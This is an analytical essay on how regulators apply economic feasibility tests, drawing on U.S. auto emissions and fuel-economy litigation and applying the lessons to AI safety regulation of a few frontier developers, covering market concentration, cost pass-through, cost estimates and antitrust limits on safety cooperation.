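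EPA predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. For Ford's hydrocarbons the factor was 0.80, which meant that the car would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used 2.5. The limit was 0.41 grams a mile, so a car that emitted 0.3 grams a mile at 4,000 miles would pass at 50,000 miles by EPA's factor, with 0.24 grams, and fail by the academy's, with 0.75. GM had hardly tested the type of catalytic converter that EPA preferred, so EPA took emissions from GM cars without converters and assumed that converters tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on them.

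In the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Leventhal compared the harm of enforcing the emissions deadline when companies couldn't meet it with the harm of delaying it when they could. An EPA official had argued that enforcing it was safer because EPA could relax the limits later if it was wrong, but probably couldn't restore a deadline once companies had relied on a suspension.

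Leventhal reached the opposite conclusion. The academy expected a one-year delay to add little pollution, because 1974 models already emitted 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Enforcing the deadline might even increase pollution, because some drivers might keep their older, dirtier cars. The new controls would add about $214 to the price of a new car and could make it stall or hesitate.

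Leventhal thought that wrongly enforcing the deadline could do much more damage. In theory, EPA could stop the sale of every car that failed to meet the limits, but about one American job in seven depended on car production, and he was sure that EPA would never use this power. He expected it to relax the limits at the last minute instead, after companies had prepared their factories to meet them.

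Ford seemed to be ahead of GM on emissions, so it was the company likely to lose if EPA relaxed the limit late. Leventhal expected EPA to choose a limit "achievable by the laggard" after Ford had already paid for controls that would probably make its cars perform worse than GM's.

Leventhal considered ways to protect the leader. EPA could require the laggard to make a certain percentage of its cars as clean as the leader's, but he thought Congress had not intended this. Congress could also compensate the leader, though he thought a court could not count on that. The law also allowed the government to make companies license patents on pollution controls to their rivals, but this would help little once each company had committed to its own system.

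This assumes that at least one company tries to get ahead. If a few companies agree to go slowly, a regulator may see no company lagging behind the others and may conclude that the technology is not feasible. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay emission controls, and the carmakers settled.

Leventhal thought wrongly enforcing the deadline would be a worse mistake than wrongly suspending it, so the companies only had to show that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable, rather than prove it beyond reasonable doubt. He thought their tests had shown this. EPA then had to show that its prediction was reliable, and it had not done so. The court sent the case back and gave EPA 60 days to decide again. It also suggested that EPA could grant the suspension but set temporary limits stricter than those for 1974.

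EPA accepted that International Harvester's light trucks could not meet the limits, but denied the company relief because others could supply enough vehicles to satisfy what it called basic demand. Leventhal agreed that the law might leave car buyers with fewer models, but he did not accept that Congress had meant to remove light trucks from the market. He also declined to exempt International Harvester alone, because its trucks would then be cheaper and probably more powerful than those of competitors that complied. Instead, he ruled that the 1975 limits did not apply to any company's light trucks.

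### The catalytic converter

In April 1973, EPA suspended the 1975 limits for a year and set temporary limits, which were stricter for California. The table compares the temporary limits with the proposals the court had discussed.

| Limit (grams per mile) | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 models | 3.4 | 39.0 |
| Ford's proposal for 1975 | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| EPA's temporary limit, most states | 1.5 | 15.0 |
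| EPA's temporary limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Academy's proposal, with one converter replacement | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

EPA set the national limit slightly stricter than the one Ford, the company furthest behind, had offered to meet, so it did not simply reward Ford for lagging. The California limit in effect required catalytic converters on a small part of the market, where a failure would have harmed the industry less.

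Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most 1975 models across the country, partly because the devices let engineers tune engines for better fuel economy. GM, which had seemed to be behind in 1973, put them on nearly all of its cars. A regulator that had based a long-term limit on what GM could do in 1972 would have greatly underestimated the company.

The 1975 cars only had to meet the temporary limits, so the success of the converter does not prove that EPA's original prediction was right. But Leventhal had assumed that the delay would last a year, and he warned that his ruling did not support further suspensions. EPA and Congress postponed the limits again anyway. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. The extra pollution from five or six years of delay was presumably much greater than the modest amount Leventhal had weighed against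 the risk to the industry.

### How the least capable carmaker set the standard

After the oil embargo of 1973 and 1974, Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which regulates the average fuel economy of all the cars a company sells in a model year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must set standards at the "maximum feasible" level. It has to consider technological feasibility, "economic practicability", the effect of other federal vehicle standards, and the country's need to save energy.

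Congress gave NHTSA mixed instructions about weak companies. The final committee report told the agency not to base a standard on the single manufacturer with the most difficulty. But it also told the agency to give such difficulties appropriate weight, because there were so few American carmakers and severe strain on any of them could reduce competition.

In practice, NHTSA often began with what it called the "least capable" manufacturer that had a substantial share of the market. For light trucks in the mid-1980s, this was Ford. In 1980, NHTSA had set a standard of 21 miles per gallon (mpg) for 1985, expecting high gasoline prices to make buyers want small trucks. When prices fell and buyers preferred larger trucks, Ford asked NHTSA to lower the standard to 19.5 mpg, and the agency did. The table shows what the agency thought each company could achieve.

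| Model year | Ford | GM | Chrysler | Light-truck standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 19.5 mpg | 20.0 mpg | 20.3 mpg | 19.5 mpg |
| 1986 | 20.4 mpg | 20.6 mpg | 21.5 mpg | 20.0 mpg |

The 1986 standard was lower than NHTSA's own forecast for Ford. The agency explained that demand for large trucks might stay strong and that GM's planned engine improvements might fail.

Four consumer and environmental groups challenged both standards in the D.C. Circuit's *Center for Auto Safety v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1986). Judge Edwards acknowledged that a standard based on Ford's abilities discouraged GM and Chrysler from doing better, since they were unlikely to add fuel-saving equipment that the law didn't require if it raised their prices. He also wrote that Ford's lawyer had admitted that GM's trucks were more efficient than Ford's because GM had more money to develop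 advanced technology. The weakest company's finances were therefore limiting what the government required of a richer one.

The court still upheld the standards. The act did not specify how much weight each factor should have, so the judges deferred to NHTSA as long as its balance was reasonable. The agency could give weight to consumer demand, but not so much that it ignored the purpose of saving fuel. Edwards called the erosion of the fuel-saving rules "disheartening".

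The groups had suggested that NHTSA keep the stricter standard and let Ford pay the penalty for missing it. The penalty was $5 for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which a company fell short, multiplied by the number of vehicles it made. The act already let the government reduce the penalty to prevent bankruptcy, or if the Federal Trade Commission certified that a reduction was necessary to prevent a substantial loss of competition. But in an earlier case the same court had allowed NHTSA to refuse to base standards on a company's ability to absorb fines, and Edwards followed that decision.

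Some companies treated the penalty as a tax anyway. The Mackinac Center, a free-market research group critical of the standards, reports that BMW and Mercedes-Benz chose to pay rather than comply. They sold relatively few cars in the United States, so their total fines were much smaller than GM's or Ford's would have been.

### Chrysler complies and its rivals get relief

For passenger cars, Congress set a standard of 27.5 mpg in the act, starting with the 1985 model year, but let NHTSA change it. GM and Ford said they could not reach 27.5 mpg in 1986. On September 30, 1985, NHTSA lowered the standard for that year to 26 mpg, which it considered the most the two companies could achieve.

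Chrysler objected that it had spent $4.8 billion converting most of its cars to front-wheel drive to comply, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Relaxes Standards on Fuel Mileage* (1985). At the original penalty rate, a company that missed the standard by 1.5 mpg would have owed $75 a car, or $300 million if it made 4 million cars. Relaxing the standard saved Chrysler's rivals from such fines but did not compensate Chrysler for its investment.

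NHTSA tried to distinguish bad luck from neglect. It said it would be wrong to lower the standard if companies had simply declined to improve their cars, much as Judge McGowan had refused to let a neglectful employer hold back a workplace rule. The agency found that GM and Ford had made serious plans to reach 27.5 mpg, but that falling gasoline prices had shifted demand toward larger cars. By 1985, the two companies could comply only by selling fewer large cars, which NHTSA predicted would eliminate hundreds of thousands of sales and tens of thousands of jobs.

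In *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1988), the D.C. Circuit upheld the lower standard in an opinion by Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. She agreed that the law would be useless if NHTSA lowered the standard whenever the largest companies said they couldn't meet it, but she accepted the agency's finding about their earlier efforts. NHTSA had estimated that the lower standard would increase American gasoline consumption by at most 0.3 percent a year. Chrysler had filed a brief asking the court to send the decision back to the agency.

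NHTSA defined an economically practicable standard as one that the industry could afford and that did not threaten it with "substantial economic hardship". This definition protects companies much more than the workplace test does, because an industry can suffer substantial hardship without any danger to its survival or competitive structure. NHTSA could therefore find a standard impracticable without finding that GM or Ford might close.

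The test of past effort was also easier to pass than it may sound, because GM and Ford had to show only that they had planned sensibly for a market that later changed, not that they had done as much as Chrysler. Chrysler faced the same gasoline prices and still expected to comply. That is good evidence that the technology existed, but not that GM could have caught up within a year. The companies also sold different kinds of cars.

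NHTSA kept the standard at 26 mpg for 1987 and 1988 and raised it to 26.5 for 1989, still below the act's 27.5 mpg. United Press International's *U.S. Bows to Ford, GM, Eases ’89 Fuel Economy Standards* (1988) reports that GM had said a return to 27.5 would probably force it to close a Texas plant with 4,000 workers. Iacocca, who had warned in 1970 that clean-air rules could stop car production, was by then chairman of Chrysler and argued that regulators should not change the rules to help less successful companies. His view of strict standards had changed with his company's position, which is a reason to be cautious about what either a leader or a laggard says is feasible.

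NHTSA was less willing to give relief retroactively. It refused to lower the passenger-car standards for 1984 and 1985 once those years had passed, and a court upheld the refusal, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *General Motors Corp. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Admin* (1990).

### Standards that vary with vehicle size

Part of the gap in fuel economy between carmakers came from the size of the cars they sold. GM's 1990 cars averaged 27.1 mpg, while Honda's averaged 30.8. In 1991, GM told a National Academies committee that its cars would have averaged 31.6 mpg if it had sold Honda's mix of sizes and transmissions. By this account, GM was not behind in technology, although GM chose the comparison itself.

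Congress addressed the difference in 2007 by requiring standards based on a vehicle attribute related to fuel economy. NHTSA uses the footprint, roughly the area between the four wheels. Suppose the target is 40 mpg for a small car and 30 mpg for a large one. A company that makes only one size has to average the target for that size. A company that makes equal numbers of both has to average about 34.3 mpg rather than 35, because the calculation averages the fuel used per mile.

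With size-based targets, a company that makes large cars no longer falls behind just because of their size, so the regulator has less reason to relax the standard for everyone. But a company can lower its own target by making bigger cars, and if many do so, the country saves less fuel than planned. The 2007 law limited this by adding a minimum average fuel economy for each company's American-made passenger cars. Size-based targets also do little for a company that is behind because it has less money for research, which is the reason Ford's lawyer had given for its trucks.

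### Tradable credits

Under the 1975 act, a company that beat the standard earned credits that it could use to cover its own shortfalls in nearby years. A lenient standard therefore also made it easier for companies to fall short in other years. When NHTSA set the 1986 truck standard below what every large American maker could achieve, it let them earn credits that would allow them to sell less efficient trucks later.

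The 2007 law allowed companies to sell credits to one another. For example, suppose two carmakers each sell a million cars under a 30 mpg standard, and one averages 32 mpg and the other 28. If the regulator followed the old practice, it might lower the standard to 28, and the leader would gain nothing from its better cars. With trading, the regulator can keep the standard at 30 and let the laggard buy the leader's surplus. Without those credits, the laggard would owe $100 million at the original penalty rate, so it should be willing to pay the leader any amount below that.

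Trading therefore gives the leader some of the reward that Leventhal feared it would lose. But in a concentrated market, the laggard may be able to buy credits only from one or two competitors, which could refuse to sell or charge almost as much as the penalty. The penalty has to be high enough to make credits worth buying, but if it is too high, sellers can use it to weaken a rival.

Credits also gave companies a new argument for weaker standards. In comments reported by Automotive Fleet, Fiat Chrysler pointed out that the industry as a whole could not have met its standards in 2016 without credits, and said that policy should reflect "market realities". But the industry's reliance on credits could equally mean that the system was working as planned, with companies using credits they had saved in earlier years to comply in a harder one.

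### Separate standards for very small carmakers

A company that makes fewer than 10,000 passenger cars a year worldwide can ask NHTSA for an alternative fuel economy standard, set at the maximum feasible level for that company. Because this test applies to individual firms, the agency can keep a stricter standard for everyone else. The exception does little harm because 10,000 cars use a tiny share of the country's gasoline, whereas the same relief for GM would have covered millions of cars.

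### Fuel economy in 2026

The credit market depends on the penalty for missing a standard. Congress reduced that penalty to zero in July 2025, so a carmaker that misses a standard now has little financial reason to buy credits. In September, NHTSA signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which lowered the standards for model years 2022 to 2031, including those for cars that people are already driving.

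The industry's average fuel economy for 2031 is expected to be 34.9 mpg instead of 49.3, according to the National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026). Some news reports give the old figure as 50.4. NHTSA based the standards on what gasoline and diesel vehicles can achieve, including hybrids without a plug. It left out electric vehicles and credits, which it says the law does not allow it to count. Carmakers will no longer be able to trade credits earned from the 2028 model year on.

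The government justified the change mainly by the price of cars, not by one carmaker's weakness. It expects the rule to save buyers about $1,290 at purchase but cost them more than $1,600 in extra fuel over the car's life, according to AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026). Companies that invested early still lose, as Chrysler did. Makers of electric cars will lose the income they earned by selling credits to older carmakers. Sue Helper, an economist who studies the industry, told NPR for *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) that weaker standards would also make American carmakers less competitive, because they would get less practice building cars the rest of the world will want.

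The rule took effect on November 30, 2026. California and other states, counties and cities have sued to overturn it, as has a group of environmental and consumer organizations. The main trade association for carmakers, whose members include GM, Ford and Toyota, supports the government in court and says the industry needs stable standards.

### Competition reviews for household appliances

The 1975 act also covers household appliances, and Congress later added protections that the fuel-economy program lacks. The Department of Energy must choose the efficiency standard that saves the most energy and is technologically feasible and "economically justified". It weighs seven factors, including the economic effect on manufacturers and customers and any loss of competition. The Attorney General must give a written opinion on any loss of competition within 60 days of the proposal.

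To study manufacturers' finances, the department interviews companies and estimates the present value of the industry's future cash flow with and without the standard. Suppose three companies make a type of freezer, and a standard would reduce the industry's value from $1 billion to $950 million. The industry would lose only 5 percent of its value, but if the whole $50 million loss fell on the smallest company, that company might leave the market, and buyers would have two suppliers. The department therefore also looks separately at groups that may suffer more than the average, such as small manufacturers.

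The Attorney General's opinion adds a check by officials who specialize in competition. They might notice that only one company owns the patent on a part that every freezer would need. But the opinion can't block a standard. It also concerns the harm a standard might do to competition, so it might not reveal the harm a relaxed standard does to a company like Chrysler.

A different provision protects companies that comply early by barring the department from replacing an appliance's efficiency standard with a weaker one. A manufacturer that has paid for new equipment therefore knows that the department cannot lower the requirement, even if a large rival falls behind. A manufacturer with annual revenue of no more than $8 million can still apply for an exemption of up to two years, but the department can grant one only after obtaining the Attorney General's views and finding that refusing would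 probably reduce competition.

The ban on weaker standards also means that if the department overestimates what manufacturers can afford, only Congress can lower the standard. Officials may respond by choosing a more cautious standard initially. A large laggard then has most of its influence before the department sets the standard, when it can still argue that a stricter one would drive it out of the market.

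## How does the test change when the industry is a handful of AI developers?

A feasibility test is harder to apply to five companies than to several hundred. Losing one of the five can weaken competition across the market, and the regulator has to get most of its cost figures from the companies it wants to regulate. An expensive rule can also benefit the companies that survive it. How much the loss of a frontier developer matters depends largely on whether cheaper models could replace the ones it offered.

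### How concentrated is the market?

Korinek and Vipra argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024) that the market for the most capable models tends toward concentration because most of a developer's costs are fixed. Training cost an estimated $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $630 million for Google's Gemini, while each answer costs very little to produce. A developer with more customers can spread the cost of training over more sales, and it can sell the same model to a hospital, a travel agent and a software company. Training costs at the frontier had also been roughly tripling every year. Korinek and Vipra expected intense competition among developers of less capable models.

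Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that AI development is not a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. In their view, high fixed costs create a natural monopoly only if they are large relative to the market. By their rough figures, $1 billion spent on training and $5 billion on running a model bring in more than $10 billion, which leaves room for several developers. They also doubt that having more users gives a company a lasting lead, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practice on problems with checkable answers, which depends more on good engineering than on user data.

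Goldstein and Salib's strongest argument concerns companies close behind the leaders. Capability rises slowly with more computing power, so a follower can come close to the best model for a fraction of the money. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which far outperformed GPT-4, for just over $5 million. They put open models, whose weights anyone can download, about six months behind the frontier. But the $5 million excludes the cost of research, as they acknowledge, and following is cheap partly because a leader has already shown what works.

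The two papers agree that only a few companies compete at the frontier (about four, by Goldstein and Salib's count) and that many compete behind it. They differ on how long a leading company can charge a premium for its lead.

Estimates of market share vary with what the researcher measures. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm, put Anthropic at 32 percent of business usage in mid-2025, OpenAI at 25, Google at 20, Meta at 9 and DeepSeek at 1. It surveyed only 150 technical decision-makers, and it is a large investor in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the investment firm a16z, put OpenAI at about 56 percent of business spending. That figure is probably out of date, since Anthropic's revenue had overtaken OpenAI's by the third quarter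 of 2026. A regulator would need current figures, and would have to choose between usage and revenue before knowing which companies the choice favored.

### Where does the industry end?

A regulator could define the industry as the five frontier developers, as every company that makes AI models, or as the developers together with the whole of the technology groups to which some of them belong. Suppose a rule costs each of the five $1 billion a year and doesn't apply to other model makers.

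| Industry | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Five frontier developers | $100 billion | 5% |
| All model makers | $125 billion | 4% |
| Five developers and their parent groups | $1 trillion | 0.5% |

The rule falls under OSHA's 1 percent screen only with the widest definition of the industry. Adding the other model makers hardly changes the ratio, but it could change the regulator's view of competition, because customers of a developer that closed would have many more suppliers to choose from.

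The regulator can define the industry one way to judge whether companies can pay and another way to judge competition. For the first, it should count the companies that would have to pay, and include a parent's money only if the law can make the parent spend it. For the second, it should count every company whose models customers would accept as a replacement. OSHA already looks beyond the companies it regulates when it considers imports and substitutes. A shop that needs a simple chatbot might accept a model six months behind the best, while a bank that uses AI to find security flaws might not. There may therefore be several markets, and the one for the most demanding customers may have only three or four sellers.

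Investments between companies blur the boundary further. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and has rights to its technology until 2032. Alphabet owns Google's AI lab and has invested in Anthropic, one of the lab's main rivals. If Anthropic failed, Google might gain customers while Alphabet lost part of its investment.

### When one developer leaves

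American competition officials measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. A single company with the whole market scores 10,000. *Guideline 1* of the Justice Department's 2023 merger guidelines treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and an increase of more than 100 points as significant. In January 2026, a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the agency was using these guidelines to assess AI mergers (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*).

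Menlo Ventures' market-share estimates give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared market shares) of between about 2,130 and 2,300, depending on how many companies make up the remaining 13 percent. How ownership is treated can affect the index more than the shares themselves. For 2023, Korinek and Vipra give OpenAI's ChatGPT 39 percent of spending, Microsoft's products built on OpenAI's models 30 percent, and Google 7 percent. Those three shares contribute 2,470 points if OpenAI and Microsoft count as separate companies and 4,810 if they count as one.

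Four developers with market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent would have an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. If the smallest closes and its customers move to the others in proportion to their shares, the remaining shares become about 44, 33 and 22 percent, and the index rises to about 3,580. The table compares this with other ways the smallest developer might leave the market.

| What happens to the smallest developer | Index | Change |
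|---|---|---|
| Closes, and customers spread among the other three | 3,580 | +580 |
| Sells to the largest developer | 3,800 | +800 |
| Sells to the developer with 20% | 3,400 | +400 |
| Sells to a company new to the market | 3,000 | None |
| Closes, and five small followers each gain 2% | 2,920 | −80 |

Ten closures in an industry of 100 equal foundries would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration only from 100 to 111. In AI, a single closure could raise it by several times the increase that officials consider significant in a merger. But if the closed developer's customers moved to followers, the market would become slightly less concentrated. Goldstein and Salib's argument about followers therefore bears directly on feasibility, and a regulator could check it by asking the developer's customers what they would use instead.

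The merger threshold would be a poor limit on closures. In a market with an index of 3,000, the closure of a developer with a share of only about 1.7 percent would raise the index by 100 points if its customers spread among the rest in proportion. A regulator that tested feasibility this way would have to treat the survival of almost every developer as essential. Any of them could then try to weaken a rule by threatening to leave, as large carmakers did. The index also treats a developer whose sales double every year the same as one that is slowly failing, although losing the first would probably harm future competition more.

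Selling a failing developer to a newcomer would do less damage than selling it to a competitor, and competition law already favors such sales. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* describes the failing-firm defense, which can allow a company to buy a competitor that would otherwise collapse. To qualify, the seller must show more than net losses. It must show a grave probability of failure and little hope of recovering through bankruptcy, and the FTC expects it to have searched widely for a better buyer. When an Ohio hospital that lost more than $37 million in 2025 tried to sell itself to a local competitor, the FTC pressed it to look further, and the hospital found a buyer with no hospital in the area. A safety regulator could give a developer extra time for a similar search, as long as someone kept guarding its model weights.

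### How much of the cost reaches customers?

The number of companies affects how much of a cost increase they can recover through higher prices. Economists often study this with a simple model, known as Cournot competition, in which n companies sell the same product and each decides how much to sell. Let the price be P = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold and a and b are constants. A company with unit cost c and sales q stops expanding when its profit on one more unit equals what it would lose by lowering the price of the units it already sells:

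P − c = b × q

Adding up this equation for all n companies, and replacing bQ with a − P, gives:

P = (a + the sum of all unit costs) / (n + 1)

If unit cost rises by a dollar at all n companies, the price rises by n/(n + 1) dollars, but if it rises at only one company, the price rises by 1/(n + 1) dollars.

| Number of companies | Passed on if all pay | Passed on if one pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
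| 5 | 83% | 17% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Suppose five developers each make $1 on every unit they sell, and a safety rule adds 60 cents to the cost of a unit. If the rule covers all five, the price rises by 50 cents, each developer's margin falls to 90 cents, and its profit before fixed costs falls by 19 percent. If the rule covers only one, the price rises by 10 cents, that developer's margin falls to 50 cents, and its profit falls by 75 percent, while each rival's profit rises by 21 percent. So even if all five could easily bear the cost together, the same cost may ruin a developer whose rivals are exempt.

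Exemptions have a similar effect. If two followers sell the same product but don't have to comply, only five of the seven companies pay the extra cost. The price then rises by five-eighths of that cost, about 38 cents instead of 50. This is a reason to be careful with revenue thresholds, since every exempt competitor makes it harder for the others to recover what they spend on safety.

Real developers sell different models and usually set prices, so these percentages are only a guide. Prices are also falling fast. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI's best public model cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) in January 2025, and that its more capable successor cost $1.25 that August. Developers may therefore pass the cost of a safety rule on to customers by cutting prices less than they otherwise would, which a regulator would have trouble detecting.

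Fixed costs don't change which price earns a developer the most profit. An audit, for example, costs the same however many answers the developer sells. It reduces the developer's profit, but prices rise only if that loss drives a company out of the market or makes it invest less.

Suppose each of the five developers earns $10 billion a year before fixed costs and spends $9 billion on research, training and other fixed costs. A new security rule adds $2 billion a year to each developer's fixed costs, so each loses $1 billion a year, and one eventually leaves the market. In the same model, the other four can then raise their margins by 20 percent, and customers buy 4 percent less at the higher price. Each remaining developer earns $14.4 billion a year before fixed costs and $3.4 billion after them, more than three times its profit before the rule.

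The economic model doesn't predict which company will leave the market. Each would rather wait for another to give up, so the one with the richest parent company or the most patient investors may outlast a better-run rival. Since testing, audits and weight security are mostly fixed costs, a regulator should pay more attention to who might leave than to how far prices might rise. The pass-through calculation is more useful for filters that check every request to an AI model, because they add to unit costs.

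### Why developers might exaggerate, or welcome, the cost

In an industry of several hundred companies, a regulator can compare many estimates of compliance costs and visit a sample of sites. With five companies, it may have only five estimates, all from companies that know how it will use them. They could all exaggerate without agreeing to, because each can see that a high estimate helps them all. American antitrust law also generally lets competitors lobby the government together.

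AI developers would run a greater antitrust risk if they agreed to hold back safety itself. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. They paid about $1 billion in fines. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks AI developers could face similar accusations if they agreed not to use certain safeguards. If every developer calls the same safeguard impractical, a regulator should therefore ask whether any of them has seriously tried it.

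Large developers may also have the opposite incentive, to understate a rule's cost. In the fixed-cost example, the four survivors would have welcomed the rule and might have understated its cost to help it pass. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned of this kind of self-interest in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an antitrust waiver to help developers slow down. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also accused the leading companies of trying to shape the rules for their own benefit.

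*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, makes the same accusation. It says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years. At $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40 percent of the revenue of a developer with $500 million in sales. A law requiring every developer to buy an evaluation on that scale would hardly affect Anthropic but could keep small companies out of the market.

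None of this proves that Amodei's motives are selfish, since a company that sincerely feared its own technology might ask for the same rules. A regulator can avoid the question of motive by calculating what each duty would cost a new entrant as well as the existing companies. If the entrant would pay far more relative to its size without being more dangerous, the regulator could provide the evaluation itself or charge according to revenue.

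Leading developers can influence technical standards too. As aicentral points out, a company that helps decide which test results are good enough for release also helps decide when a rival's model can go on sale. The leaders would probably choose tests that their own models already pass. An independent body could set the passing score, with developers advising only on how to run the test.

### Checking what developers say

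Audited accounts can show what a developer has already spent, but they are less useful for estimating the cost of a safeguard that nobody has bought yet. Ordinary accounts also rarely separate safety spending from other spending. For example, securing model weights against theft protects both the public and the developer's trade secrets, so a company would probably do some of it anyway. The regulator could define each category of safety spending and require auditors to check it. It could also compare a developer's cost estimates with what the company tells investors, since a developer may tell officials that a rule would be ruinous but describe it in its prospectus as a minor risk.

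The regulator could also base its estimate on the best performer. Suppose five developers report that a security program would cost them $100 million, $110 million, $120 million, $200 million and $220 million a year. If the regulator uses the average, $150 million, the developer with the highest estimate can raise it by $10 million by adding $50 million to its own figure. That exaggeration has no effect if the regulator uses the lowest figure, and a single honest developer is enough to keep the estimate down.

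The lowest figure can also mislead. The $100 million developer might own its data centers while the others rent theirs, or it might be understating the cost because it wants the rule to hurt its rivals. The regulator should ask it to prove the figure with contracts and invoices, then let the others explain why they would have to pay more. This is easier with five companies than with several hundred. These checks don't help if all five exaggerate, so the regulator would also need an estimate from someone outside the industry, such as a security contractor or a government laboratory that has done similar work.

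### What competitors can agree on

Developers could lower the cost of safety by working together. But section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow down could look like a plan to restrict output. A law that protects some joint research only partly covers such agreements.

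Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, and distinguished this from sharing prices, costs, output or business plans. By analogy, AI developers could probably warn each other about a new way of misusing models. An agreement on when to release models or how fast to develop them would be much legally riskier.

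Cost information is sensitive, so developers shouldn't exchange their estimates and present the regulator with a single industry figure. Each should send its own figures to the regulator in confidence, which would also make it harder for them to coordinate on exaggerated costs.

Companies have been careful even about joint testing, which is less sensitive. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 but only those already released, possibly because they feared that access to unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, cites an April 2026 report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about attempts to copy their models but were unsure how much the law allowed. The center has recommended a market-share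 threshold of 25 percent for joint research, according to aicentral. By Menlo Ventures' figures, Anthropic alone would exceed that threshold.

Many competition specialists think developers don't need a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. David Lawrence, another former antitrust official, goes further, arguing that the law protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe because they increase output in the end.

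Private plaintiffs may disagree with guidance from federal agencies, and that guidance would not bind a judge. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such agreements needed special protection. A legislature that wanted developers to slow down could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring them to, because companies don't make an agreement with one another by obeying the same law.

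### Foreign competition

Judge McGowan let OSHA consider whether an industry would lose customers to imports, and an AI regulator could reasonably delay a rule for the same reason. It would first need evidence that customers would switch to a foreign model whose developer didn't bear the rule's cost, and that a delay would reduce that loss of customers.

The existence of a capable foreign model doesn't show that customers would switch to it. A Menlo Ventures survey estimated that DeepSeek had only 1 percent of business usage in mid-2025, despite the attention its models had attracted. Some businesses may have avoided it because they worried about security or Chinese law, and they might not switch to it even if American models cost slightly more. The survey is old for this industry, so a regulator would want evidence of contracts that developers had recently lost, customers' tests of competing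 models, and records of how sales had responded to earlier price changes.

Foreign developers may have to comply too. The New York and Illinois filing rules, for example, would apply to a foreign company with enough revenue if it operated a frontier model in either state. American developers are at a greater disadvantage in sales abroad, where the rule may not apply to foreign rivals, and against open models, which American businesses can download and run without paying the developer.

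A delay is useful if something will change before it ends, such as another country adopting a similar rule or a cheaper safeguard becoming available. If no such change is likely, the industry will face the same competition at the new deadline and can make the same argument again.

Claims about lost time need separate scrutiny. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of their foreign rivals, and a new rule requires a three-month safety review before each release. If developers can work on the next model during the review, every release comes three months later, and the lead falls to three months and stays there. If the review stops all training, they lose another three months with each new model, and the lead is gone after two models. The lead may shrink less if foreign developers learn by copying the outputs of American models, because the foreign developers would also have to wait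 for each release.

Politicians may also fear that a rival government will get the most powerful AI first. That could be a good reason to reject a rule, but it has nothing to do with whether American developers could afford to comply. Officials should make that argument openly instead of presenting it as a finding of economic infeasibility.

Anthropic has made its willingness to pause development depend on what its competitors do. In February 2026, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a later essay quoted in Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected to join a slowdown or temporary halt, provided its rivals "at or near the frontier" did the same and could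 prove it.

The February condition offers the least protection when the race is closest, because then no developer has a significant lead. The condition in the essay could work in a close race, but only if someone can check what the other developers are doing. If all five American developers made the same promise, they might all pause, or each might keep waiting for the others to pause first. A regulator that ordered all five to pause and inspected them would solve that problem within the United States.

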